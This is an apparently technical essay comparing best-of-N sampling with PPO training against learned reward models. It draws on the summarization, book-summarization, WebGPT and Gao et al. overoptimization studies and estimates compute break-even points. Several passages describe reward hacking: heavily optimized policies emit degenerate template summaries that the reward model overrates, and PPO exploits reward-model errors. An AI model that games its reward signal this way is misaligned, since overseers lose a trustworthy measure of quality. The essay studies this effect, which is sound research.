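In a separate experiment, the researchers trained PPO policies with different values of β against the same earlier reward model and had labelers compare the results with the reference summaries. Stronger optimization improved the summaries at first. Past a certain point, labelers liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences.

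The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from the baseline. They are long and badly spelled, and nearly all follow one template. The summary of a complaint about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then adds the supposed harm to the lease, an insult and a plea for help. The summaries of posts by a man who wants to take up gymnastics and an employee who left a password on a work computer use much the same words. Each summary still gives a rough idea of the post, which may partly explain why the reward model scored them well. The pleas also resemble the "What should I do?" that the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored too highly, so the earlier version probably had a similar bias.

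Best-of-N could not have produced this policy, because the formula for its KL divergence implies that reaching 250 nats would take about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per summary. By the same formula, best-of-2048 reaches only 6.6 nats.

How far a system can safely optimize depends on the quality of the metric as well as on the distance from the baseline. Results from selecting by ROUGE peaked and began to decline somewhere within those 6.6 nats, while the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy won 61% of its comparisons at 18 nats.

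### The book-summarization project

OpenAI's next summarization project did not use best-of-N. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarize short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. For each comparison, they typically drew two samples at a temperature of 1, without using a reward model to select them. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. They mention expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate the best results of a search, only as a question for future work.

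Human raters picked the paper's showcase summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* as the best of six from the reinforcement learning model, after the model had generated them. The computation required may have been one reason to avoid selection inside the system. An average book required about 200 passage summaries and 20 summaries at the next level, so best-of-64 at every step would have required more than 14,000 summaries per book.

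The book project filled a gap in the earlier study. Stiennon and colleagues had used thousands of labeler hours on comparisons and could not put the same effort into high-quality written summaries for the supervised models. Some of PPO's advantage might therefore have come from better data, especially since Reddit users' summaries are often poor, as Wu and colleagues point out. In the book project, the same trained labelers wrote summaries and made comparisons.

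For a 6-billion-parameter model summarizing short passages, reinforcement learning with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as supervised training on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised training on 20,000 summaries. A comparison took about a third as long to collect as a written summary, so the advantage was larger per hour of human work. These results support using human comparisons, but Wu and colleagues tried only reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether comparisons would have helped best-of-N as much.

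## Why best-of-N beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues optimized a 175-billion-parameter baseline against the same reward model in two ways. For best-of-N, they drew 64 complete browsing sessions per question and returned the answer with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, they trained the model with PPO and drew one answer. When people compared each system's answers with single answers from the baseline, they preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the PPO answers 58% of the time.

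Because a gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds of winning, these percentages convert directly to the reward scale:

$$\log\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.75 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32$$

| 175B system | Answers drawn per question | Preferred over the baseline | Gain on the reward scale | KL from the baseline, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 58% | 0.32 | about 12 |
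| Best-of-64 | 64 | 68% | 0.75 | at most 3.2 |

Best-of-64 therefore gained more than twice as much as PPO while moving about a quarter as far from the baseline. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of the two. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the difference of 0.43 would mean that people preferred the best-of-64 answer to the PPO answer about 61% of the time. Real preferences may not fit the model exactly, especially if the two methods improved different qualities.

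### Sixty-four samples against one

In WebGPT, best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning by doing 64 times as much browsing and writing for every question. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes that researchers often use best-of-N as a baseline for reinforcement learning but calls it "better seen as an inference-time scaling method".

PPO uses its extra compute up front, during training. At the largest model size, training took 18 rounds of 65,536 completions each, or about 1.2 million in total (a completion is normally one browser command or one answer). A best-of-64 answer can take up to about 6,500 completions, so roughly 180 answers at the maximum session length would take as many completions as the whole PPO training run. The real break-even number is higher, because PPO also has to update the weights and many sessions end early. Even so, a service that answered thousands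 of questions a day would soon use more compute on best-of-64 than it would have used on PPO.

Far fewer than 64 samples may be enough to match PPO. Nakano and colleagues also tested N = 4 and N = 16, but they plotted those results without printing the percentages. The 68% for best-of-64 allows a rough estimate, if we assume that the log-odds of people preferring the answer to the baseline's grow in proportion to the expected highest of N normally distributed rewards. The log-odds would then be 0.33 for best-of-4 and 0.57 for best-of-16, which means people would prefer them to the baseline about 58% and 64% of the time.

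By this estimate, best-of-N matches PPO at about four samples. It would need even fewer if the reward model's errors were already limiting the result at N = 64. OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law is consistent with this, since it describes the improvement from best-of-4 as significant.

### Adding PPO to best-of-N

Best-of-N can also sample from the PPO model. Nakano and colleagues tried this at all three model sizes, with N = 4 for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion one and 64 for the 175-billion one. When each model gave a single answer, people slightly preferred PPO to the baseline. When both models used best-of-N, PPO no longer had an advantage, and the researchers left it out of their final system for simplicity.

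The WebGPT paper suggests two reasons why combining PPO with best-of-N gave little benefit over best-of-N alone. First, both methods optimize against the same reward model. If PPO has already raised the scores partly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, selecting the highest-scoring of its answers tends to favor more of the same mistakes. Second, PPO makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-N less to choose from.

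PPO would not have to remove much variety from its answers to cancel its own benefit. Best-of-64 raised the baseline by 0.75 points, and the best of 64 draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so each standard deviation of reward-model score was worth about 0.32 points of human preference. The PPO model starts 0.32 points ahead, so choosing the best of 64 PPO answers needs to add only 0.43 points, or 0.18 per standard deviation, to match best-of-64 from the baseline. PPO's head start would therefore disappear if one standard deviation became worth 43% less. Less varied answers would reduce that value, and so would scores that predict human preference less well.

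The paper doesn't separate these two causes. It would help to know how widely the reward model's scores varied among the PPO model's answers to the same question, and how often people agreed with the reward model about which of two such answers was better. Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the reinforcement learning objective to suit best-of-N, but left this to future work.

### More attempts

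Nakano and colleagues offer four possible explanations for best-of-N's win over PPO. The simplest is that more attempts help because they use more inference compute. Experiments that gave the baseline and the PPO model equal numbers of samples support this. The PPO model was better when each drew one answer, and the two were about equal when each drew 64. The baseline with best-of-N beat PPO only when it could draw many answers and PPO could draw one.

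Additional samples don't guarantee that best-of-N will win in other settings. Gao and colleagues ran experiments with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used up to 60,000 samples for best-of-N and gave their PPO policies no such selection step, yet PPO still reached a higher peak gold reward. Something else about WebGPT must have made the additional samples more valuable or PPO less effective.

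PPO also samples many answers, but it does so during training. *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's 2023 language models, draws a related contrast between PPO, which generates one answer per prompt, and a form of rejection sampling that explores K answers and fine-tunes the model on the selected ones. A model trained with PPO has to generalize from single attempts at many questions to new ones, while best-of-N can sample 64 answers to the user's own question.

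### Hindsight on an unpredictable web

WebGPT has to choose a search query or link before the next page loads. Suppose that 30% of sessions find a very good source by chance, and that nothing in the search results shows which link leads to it. Training can't then help the model choose the right link, but if the system runs four sessions, the chance that at least one finds the source rises to 76%. The reward model scores each answer together with its references, so it can favor an answer from a session that found the source.

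One of the paper's sample answers, to a randomly chosen question, shows how much can depend on a single page. Asked why people consider certain words "bad", the best-of-64 system collected five quotations, three of them from a Vermont Public Radio page about that question, and its answer cites only that page. A session that missed the page would have had to build its answer from other material.

OpenAI's post says that best-of-64 won "perhaps in part" because it could browse many more websites. However, a single session can also benefit from hindsight, because the model can go back from a disappointing page and try another link, using up to 100 actions. PPO could in principle teach it to search more persistently.

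While designing their PPO training, Nakano and colleagues also found that the answering stage explained slightly more of the variation in reward-model scores than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. Much of what best-of-64 selects for must therefore come from how the model writes its answer once the sources are fixed. They used the same finding to make training more efficient. After each full session, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same references, which roughly halved the number of samples needed.

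We can estimate how well selection would work if every answer used the same references. If browsing and answering each contributed half of the variance in scores, fixing the references would reduce the standard deviation to 1/√2, or 71%, of its full value. Selecting the best of 64 answers would then gain about 0.53 points instead of 0.75, and people would prefer the selected answer to the baseline's about 63% of the time, still above PPO's 58%. This estimate assumes that the reward model scores writing as accurately as it scores sources, which nobody has checked. The paper doesn't include an experiment comparing 64 complete sessions with 64 answers from one session, which would show how much of the gain depends on browsing.

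### Reward-model data from the wrong policies for PPO

The reward model learned mostly from comparisons of answers from the baseline and best-of-N. If an early reward model overvalued some feature, best-of-N would tend to return answers with that feature, labelers would reject some of them, and the next reward model could learn from those rejections. Reward model mistakes that only PPO exploited would rarely appear in the data.

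PPO can also move the model much further from the baseline. Best-of-64 makes no session more than 64 times as likely as it was under the baseline. At 12 nats of KL divergence, the typical session from the PPO model is about e¹², or 160,000, times as likely as it was before training. The change to each token may be small, since a session has many tokens, but small changes in a consistent direction can add up to a style that is rare in the reward model's training data.

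The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the validation reward model was less reliable for PPO's answers than for best-of-N's. It was trained on the same kind of data as the reward model that PPO was optimizing, so its training data probably had the same gaps.

*RS-DPO* (2024), a paper on combining rejection sampling with another training method, found a similar pattern with different models. Replacing a reward model trained on another dataset with one trained on WebGPT's comparisons noticeably lowered PPO's results on both of the paper's benchmarks. Rejection sampling's results did not fall in the same way. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated test of general instruction following, was 68% with the WebGPT reward model and 60% with the other. But rejection sampling here meant fine-tuning on the selected answers. The policies also answered general prompts without browsing, so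 both methods probably applied the WebGPT reward model to answers unlike its training data.

A lack of PPO answers in the reward model's training data is not enough on its own to make PPO lose. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward models also learned from pairs of answers by the policy, apparently before any optimization, yet PPO reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-N. Early in optimization, however, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-N to achieve the same gold reward. WebGPT stopped PPO fairly early, so it may have compared the methods at a stage where best-of-N improves answers more for the same increase in reward.

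Gao and colleagues also gave PPO a better reward signal. They trained most of their reward models on 90,000 comparisons whose labels always agreed with the gold model, whereas WebGPT had about 16,000 comparisons from people who often disagreed. Their policies also did not browse the web. Any of these differences could explain why PPO did better in their experiments, so we can't tell which of WebGPT's conditions hurt PPO.

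The evidence from the summarization project is also ambiguous. The reward model's final dataset included many PPO summaries, and best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at equal reward, as we would expect if training on PPO's answers protects against its mistakes. But summarization involves no unpredictable web pages, so the result fits the hindsight explanation just as well.

### Tuning PPO and the baseline

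PPO requires choosing the size of each update, the strength of the KL penalty and when to stop training. Best-of-N avoids these choices, although it still needs a sampling temperature. If WebGPT used poor settings for PPO, PPO's 58% would underestimate what reinforcement learning could have achieved with the same reward model.

The WebGPT researchers had limited means of finding better PPO settings, of which the size of the updates mattered most. Each PPO round took several hours. Human evaluations were expensive and noisy, so the researchers compared only "a couple of different KL budgets" for the 175-billion-parameter model before settling on about 12 nats. They put less effort into tuning the smaller models, stopping PPO at 10.5 nats for the 760-million-parameter model and 6.8 nats for the 13-billion-parameter one. There are no repeated runs to show how much PPO's result depended on such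 choices, so PPO may have been poorly tuned.

PPO initially had a much larger lead over the behavior-cloning model. The researchers closed much of that gap just by tuning the behavior-cloning model's training length and sampling temperature, using human evaluations and reward-model scores. For example, the reward-model score usually kept improving with training after the model's predictions of held-out demonstrations were at their best. Stopping at that point would have produced a weaker baseline and made PPO look better.

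A better baseline also improves best-of-N, which draws its candidates from that model. The adjustments to the baseline may have produced some of the improvements PPO would otherwise have made, such as fewer careless answers, while leaving enough variety for selection to work. The 58% measures PPO's gain over a carefully tuned model, and its gain over a hastily trained one would probably be larger.

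A bug also affected PPO at the two smaller sizes. The researchers kept a running average of each reward model's weights during training and normally used that average as the finished model, because averaging smooths out fluctuations from the last few updates. PPO mistakenly used the unaveraged weights of the 760-million- and 13-billion-parameter reward models, while best-of-N used the averages, so the two methods were not optimizing exactly the same reward model at those sizes.

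The bug did not affect the 175-billion-parameter model, so the 68% and 58% results stand. It does weaken the evidence that PPO adds little to best-of-N across model sizes, because that result appeared at three sizes and the bug affected the two smaller ones.

Of the four explanations, the number of attempts has the most direct support, because PPO was at least as good as the baseline whenever both sampled the same number of answers. The shortage of PPO answers in the reward model's data is also a plausible contributor, because the validation model's predictions for PPO were poor. Hindsight and tuning could each explain part of the difference, but WebGPT's experiments don't isolate either.

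### How good the final system was

The final system used the 175-billion-parameter baseline with best-of-64 sampling and without PPO. Labelers preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by human demonstrators using the same browser. Factual accuracy was about the same. Nakano and colleagues take the result as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates demonstrators wouldn't normally be expected to beat them. They add that such a model still could, if it made fewer careless errors than the demonstrators.

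A win rate of 56% corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points over the demonstrators. Selection had added 0.75 points, so the baseline would have been about 0.51 points behind them, and people would have preferred its answers about 37% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the PPO model would have won about 45% of the time. These estimates rely on adding up results from separate comparisons, but they suggest that selection moved the model from behind the demonstrators to ahead of them.

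People preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the citations and hired new contractors, giving them only brief instructions. The best earlier system's answers were preferred to the same kind of Reddit answer 23% of the time, though that system used much less compute than even the smallest WebGPT model. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful. Without references, the contractors found it harder to check facts, and differences in style could reveal which answer came from Reddit. Many Reddit questions also receive only a few low-effort answers.

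Both browsing and best-of-N selection contributed to the final system's quality. The researchers tested the baseline on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, with a single sample rather than best-of-N. GPT-3, fine-tuned to extract a short answer from WebGPT's longer one, answered 69.5% of the questions correctly. With the same fine-tuning but without WebGPT's output, GPT-3 answered 58.7% correctly.

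The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. With best-of-64, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. A model can score well on truth alone by refusing to answer. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed unfinished sentences, which accidentally left about 3% of answers empty. They counted these as true but uninformative.

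All three WebGPT models did better than every GPT-3 model on both measures. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that the 760-million-parameter model gained more from the WebGPT method than from being scaled up to 175 billion parameters, which takes about 220 times as much training compute. It estimates that training the reward model took about 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. The WebGPT method here includes browsing, demonstrations and best-of-4, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone.

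The best system still did worse than people on TruthfulQA, which OpenAI attributed partly to answers that quoted unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish will lead to success, the best-of-64 system answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the shift from Reddit questions to a different kind caused such failures, and suggest training on questions chosen to provoke them.

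## Dividing inference compute between model size and number of samples

With a fixed amount of compute per question, a system like WebGPT can use a larger model or draw more answers from a smaller one. Nakano and colleagues plotted the quality of best-of-N answers from all three sizes of WebGPT policy against the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per question, from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. They measured quality with the 175-billion-parameter validation reward model. The reward model that selected the answer always had the same number of parameters as the policy, so a larger size improved both the writing and the selection.

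A combination of size and N is compute-efficient if no cheaper combination scores as well. The researchers took their three main systems from this efficient frontier. If each sample's cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the systems compare as follows:

| System | Parameters × samples | Cost relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 760M best-of-4 | 3 billion | |
| 13B best-of-16 | 208 billion | 68 times |
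| 175B best-of-64 | 11,200 billion | 54 times |

Nakano and colleagues concluded that it is generally efficient to use some rejection sampling, "but not too much". Most of the extra compute along the frontier went into larger models. The number of parameters grew 17-fold between the first two systems and 13-fold between the last two, while the number of samples grew fourfold each time. N therefore rose roughly with the square root of model size, although three systems are too few to establish a rule.

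The frontier also implies that a small model with best-of-N selection can beat a much larger one without it. The 13B best-of-16 system uses about 19% more compute than a single answer from the 175B model. If the 13B system is on the frontier, the single 175B answer must have scored lower, because it uses less compute. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Snell and colleagues later found a similar advantage for smaller models with more test-time compute on many tasks.

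### Scoring, browsing and waiting

Multiplying parameters by samples leaves out the reward model and assumes that every sample has the same length. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a paper on self-correction in reasoning models, uses a fuller estimate. For N samples of equal length, it comes to

$$C = N \times 2P\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}) \;+\; N \times 2P_{\text{RM}}\,T_{\text{RM}}$$

where P and P_RM are the numbers of parameters in the policy and the reward model, T_in and T_out are the tokens the policy reads and writes, and T_RM is the number of tokens the reward model reads. The factor of 2 covers one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token.

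In summarization, the policy and the reward model both process the post and the summary, so scoring doubles the number of operations if the two models are the same size. Scoring adds proportionally much less in WebGPT, because the reward model processes only the question, the finished answer and its references, while the policy processes a new view of the browser at every step.

Scoring is also faster per operation than generation, because the reward model can process all the tokens at once, while the policy has to write them one at a time. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) estimates that generating 92,160 solutions to math problems took 48 to 60 GPU-hours and scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model took 4 to 6, about a tenth as long.

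Best-of-64 runs 64 browsing sessions, each with its own searches and page loads, whether the policy has 760 million parameters or 175 billion. Counting these searches and page loads would favor a larger model with fewer samples. The ratios of 68 and 54 would also be too low if larger models browsed for longer, but Nakano and colleagues don't report average session lengths or explain how they counted operations.

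Drawing more samples is better than using a larger model for keeping waiting time short, because a server can generate the samples in parallel. For N = 2, *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) predicts that generation will add only a modest delay, since each run of the model can produce the next token of both answers. It identifies scoring as the main source of added delay.

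*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why larger batches take longer. Some answers may have to wait for space on the server, decoding more answers together can slow each token, and the system can't choose an answer until the longest one is finished. The third reason could matter a great deal in WebGPT. If 3% of sessions used all 100 browser actions, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 64 did, so the user would usually wait for a session of maximum length.

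### Exchange rates between samples, parameters and data

The WebGPT paper also reports that doubling the policy's parameters raised its validation score by about 0.09, and doubling the number of human demonstrations raised it by about 0.13. On their own, these gains would raise the preference rate against the original model from 50% to about 52% and 53%, respectively.

Going from 1 sample to 64 doubles the number of samples six times. People preferred best-of-64 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points. Doubling the policy's parameters six times would add about 0.54 points, enough for a 63% preference rate. By this rough arithmetic, which is not in the WebGPT paper, taking more samples helps more than enlarging the policy for the same increase in inference compute.

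Matching the 0.75 points would take a policy with more than 300 times as many parameters, or about 55 times as many demonstrations (roughly 330,000). At 15 minutes each, those demonstrations would take contractors over 80,000 hours.

The average over six doublings hides how quickly the benefit of sampling falls. If rewards follow a normal distribution and the gain in human preference is proportional to the expected highest score, the 0.75 points divide up like this:

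| Increase in samples | Estimated gain in reward |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.15 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.11 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.10 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.09 |

The first doubling of samples helps about twice as much as doubling the parameters, but the sixth helps only about as much. Both kinds of doubling increase inference compute equally under the simple measure, so a system should add samples until another doubling helps no more than doubling the parameters would. This would happen at around N = 64, the value Nakano and colleagues chose for their largest model.

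The same reasoning doesn't explain why WebGPT used only 16 samples for the 13B model and 4 for the 760M model. Part of the reason may be that the frontier experiment enlarged the reward model along with the policy, so moving up a size gained more than 0.09 per doubling. Smaller reward models are also less accurate, which reduces the value of each extra sample.

The comparison has several other weaknesses. The 0.75 comes from human choices and the 0.09 from a reward model's scores. The validation model predicted human preferences well for best-of-N, but nobody tested whether it compared policies of different sizes equally well. Nakano and colleagues describe the parameter trend as noisy, and it rests on only three sizes. Doubling 175 billion parameters six times would give about 11 trillion, far beyond the range they measured. The gain from sampling was measured only on the largest model.

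The reward model can be a different size from the policy. In WebGPT, doubling the reward model's parameters raised its accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons it was trained on raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, a 13B reward model would be about 1.5 points less accurate than a 175B one. Pairing a large policy with a smaller reward model might therefore have saved some compute with little loss of quality, but the frontier experiment did not include such pairs.

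### How many queries it takes to repay PPO

Because the extra cost of best-of-N grows with every query, it eventually exceeds the one-time cost of training with PPO. Let F be the cost of PPO training and c the cost of generating one sample. After Q queries, the PPO system has cost F + Qc and the best-of-N system has cost QNc. The two are equal when

$$Q = \frac{F}{(N-1)\,c}$$

Best-of-N uses less total compute than PPO until the number of queries passes the break-even point. The supervised baseline, the human comparisons and the reward model don't affect that point because both systems need them.

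In the summarization project, for example, training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO took a large fixed amount of compute up front, roughly 320 GPU-days, or about 27.6 million GPU-seconds. Stiennon and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. They don't report how long the model took to write one summary, but we can estimate it from the training run.

PPO trained on 1 million episodes of one summary each, so an episode took about 28 GPU-seconds on average. In each episode, the policy generates a summary, and three other models of the same size process it: the reward model, the supervised baseline (for the KL penalty) and a value model that predicts the reward. This takes four forward passes, or runs of a model over the text. PPO then goes over each batch four times to update the policy and the value model. A backward pass, which computes how to change the weights,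 takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so updating one model, which requires one of each, takes about as much as three forward passes. The updates therefore add the equivalent of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 forward passes, for a total of 28.

One forward pass over a post and its summary thus took about 1 GPU-second. If writing a summary costs this much and scoring it costs the same again, the break-even points are:

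| N | Queries to repay PPO, counting generation only | Queries to repay PPO, counting scoring too |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 million | 1.8 million |
| 16 | 1.8 million | 890,000 |
| 64 | 440,000 | 220,000 |
| 512 | 54,000 | 27,000 |

The last column adds N scoring passes per query to the formula's denominator. These figures are less sensitive to hardware than they may seem, since a faster GPU speeds up both training and sampling, but they do depend on how efficiently the system generates text. Generating tokens one at a time usually takes longer than scoring them, so a summary may have taken more than 1 GPU-second, which would lower the break-even points.

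In WebGPT, PPO training would have saved as much compute as it used much sooner, because each best-of-64 answer needs so much browsing. If training the largest model also took four rounds of updates on each of its 1.2 million completions, the run used about as much compute as 5,000 best-of-64 answers with browsing sessions of maximum length. The number of answers would be higher if the sessions were shorter.

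More recent projects needed very different amounts of compute for training. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods of learning from human feedback, found that PPO performance peaked after less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs, or under 16 GPU-hours. Best-of-N sampling worked best with N around 16, which takes about 16 times the inference compute of a single sample. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to solve math problems at about $10,000, and the cost of running it at half a cent per problem. For image generation, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) calculates that best-of-16 sampling would use as much compute as 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

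We can compare the language-model examples by setting N to 16 and ignoring scoring. The AlpacaFarm row borrows the estimate of 1 GPU-second per sample from the summarization project:

| Training run | Fixed cost | Cost per sample | Queries to repay it at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for summarization, Stiennon and colleagues | 7,680 GPU-hours | 1 GPU-second (estimated) | 1.8 million |
| PPO in *AlpacaFarm* | Under 16 GPU-hours | 1 GPU-second (assumed) | Under 3,900 |
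| Math training in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* | $10,000 | $0.005 | 133,000 |

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, required even more one-time training compute. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest models, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning. (A petaflop/s-day is the compute of a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) If a 175-billion-parameter model processed 1,000 tokens per answer, best-of-16 would use as much compute as PPO training after about 1 million queries.

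*ML-Agent* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an agent trained to carry out machine-learning tasks, dividing its one-time cost by the saving per run. Collecting examples, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost $323 in total, including only $29 for reinforcement learning. The agent typically needed a few thousand runs to recover the $323 when compared with strong agents that relied on prompting.

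A new project can use far more compute than one training run. Nathan Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final few runs. If PPO took 10 times as much compute in total as its final run, every break-even point in these tables would be 10 times as high. Best-of-N also needs some development, though probably less.

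The break-even formula compares compute, so N should be the smallest value that gives answers as good as PPO's. In WebGPT, that value may have been only about 4. With an N of 4 instead of 64, each answer requires 3 extra samples instead of 63, so PPO needs 21 times as many queries to save as much compute as its training used.

Bhatnagar measured this value of N directly for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. With a perfect selector, which finds a correct image whenever the samples include one, the original model needed about 7.5 samples to match a single image from the trained model across 398 prompts. When a vision-language model chose the image, even 32 samples were not enough.

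The answer also depended on the prompt. On the four fifths of prompts that did not specify where objects should be, best-of-16 with the vision-language model was about as good as one image from the trained model. On the others, such as a request for one object to the left of another, the original model fell short of that quality even with 32 samples and a perfect selector, so there was no break-even point within the range tested.

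## When a larger N makes answers worse

An answer can get the highest score because it is the best one or because the reward model scored it too high. A larger N makes it more likely that the sample includes answers of both kinds, so best-of-N selects for the reward model's errors as well as for quality. Whether the answers eventually get worse as N grows depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

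### Ordinary noise and rare large errors

Suppose that each score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 64 scores about 3.3 points above average. Gao and colleagues prove how much of that is real. With quality and score both measured from their averages,

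$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is about 1.65 points better than average and the reward model overrates it by the same amount. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the fraction would be one fifth and the gain would fall to 1.05 points. A perfect reward model would gain nearly as much with best-of-4, so noise of this size wastes most of the 64 samples. It doesn't make a larger N harmful, because under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality.

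Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and gives the other one 10 extra points, whatever its quality. Shown two random answers, this model would put them in the right order 99.9% of the time. But once an overrated answer appears among the N candidates, it wins:

| N | Chance that the batch contains an overrated answer | Average quality of the returned answer |
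|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.20 |
| 128 | 12% | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 2,500 | 92% | 0.88 |

At N = 2,500, the returned answers are worse than with best-of-4. At larger N, quality slowly recovers because the system can choose among several answers that are overrated by the same amount, so the highest-scoring one is also the best of them.

Quality does not recover this way when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. If the chance of an error above z falls only as 1/z², the largest error among 10,000 answers is typically around 100 points, while the best answer is less than 4 standard deviations better than average. Best-of-N then almost always selects the answer with the largest error. As N grows, the average quality of the selected answer falls back to that of a single sample.

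A reward model's errors can also be systematic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer ones are always better. It learns to reward length, which works until the selected answers are so long that extra length no longer improves them. The researchers expect this kind of failure, where the selected answers are unlike the reward model's training data, to explain most of the decline they measured.

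### Replacing people with a gold reward model

The 2020 summarization project had already shown quality rising and then falling as optimization increased. Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The prompts were general instructions, and the main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

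Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial policy's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. In the best-of-N formula, a is the rate at which the gold score first improves, and b controls how soon the improvement turns into a decline. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it on up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than fitting the original data. The PPO formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fit worse or needed an extra coefficient.

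Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Training on more comparisons also raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

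Using a larger policy did not make overoptimization worse. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

One of the paper's examples follows best-of-N on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

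| N | Selected answer, shortened | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On a single question, the proxy score can only rise as N grows, while the gold score jumps around. The curves become smooth only after averaging over many questions. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge when the sponge is the right answer. Because it is a convenient stand-in for human judgment, these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model, but not how far that model departs from people. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. They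 also mention visually similar results on WebGPT's task.

### Where the peak falls

The best-of-N formula gives the peak directly. Its slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at

$$d^{*} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

To turn this into a number of samples, we can square d* to get the KL divergence and set it equal to the formula for best-of-N:

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx e^{\,1 + a^2/4b^2}$$

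Gao and colleagues plot the fitted coefficients without printing their values. The values of b below are therefore invented, with a set to 1, to show how the peak behaves:

| b (illustrative) | Peak d | KL at the peak, in nats | N at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 43 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 147 | 1.00 |
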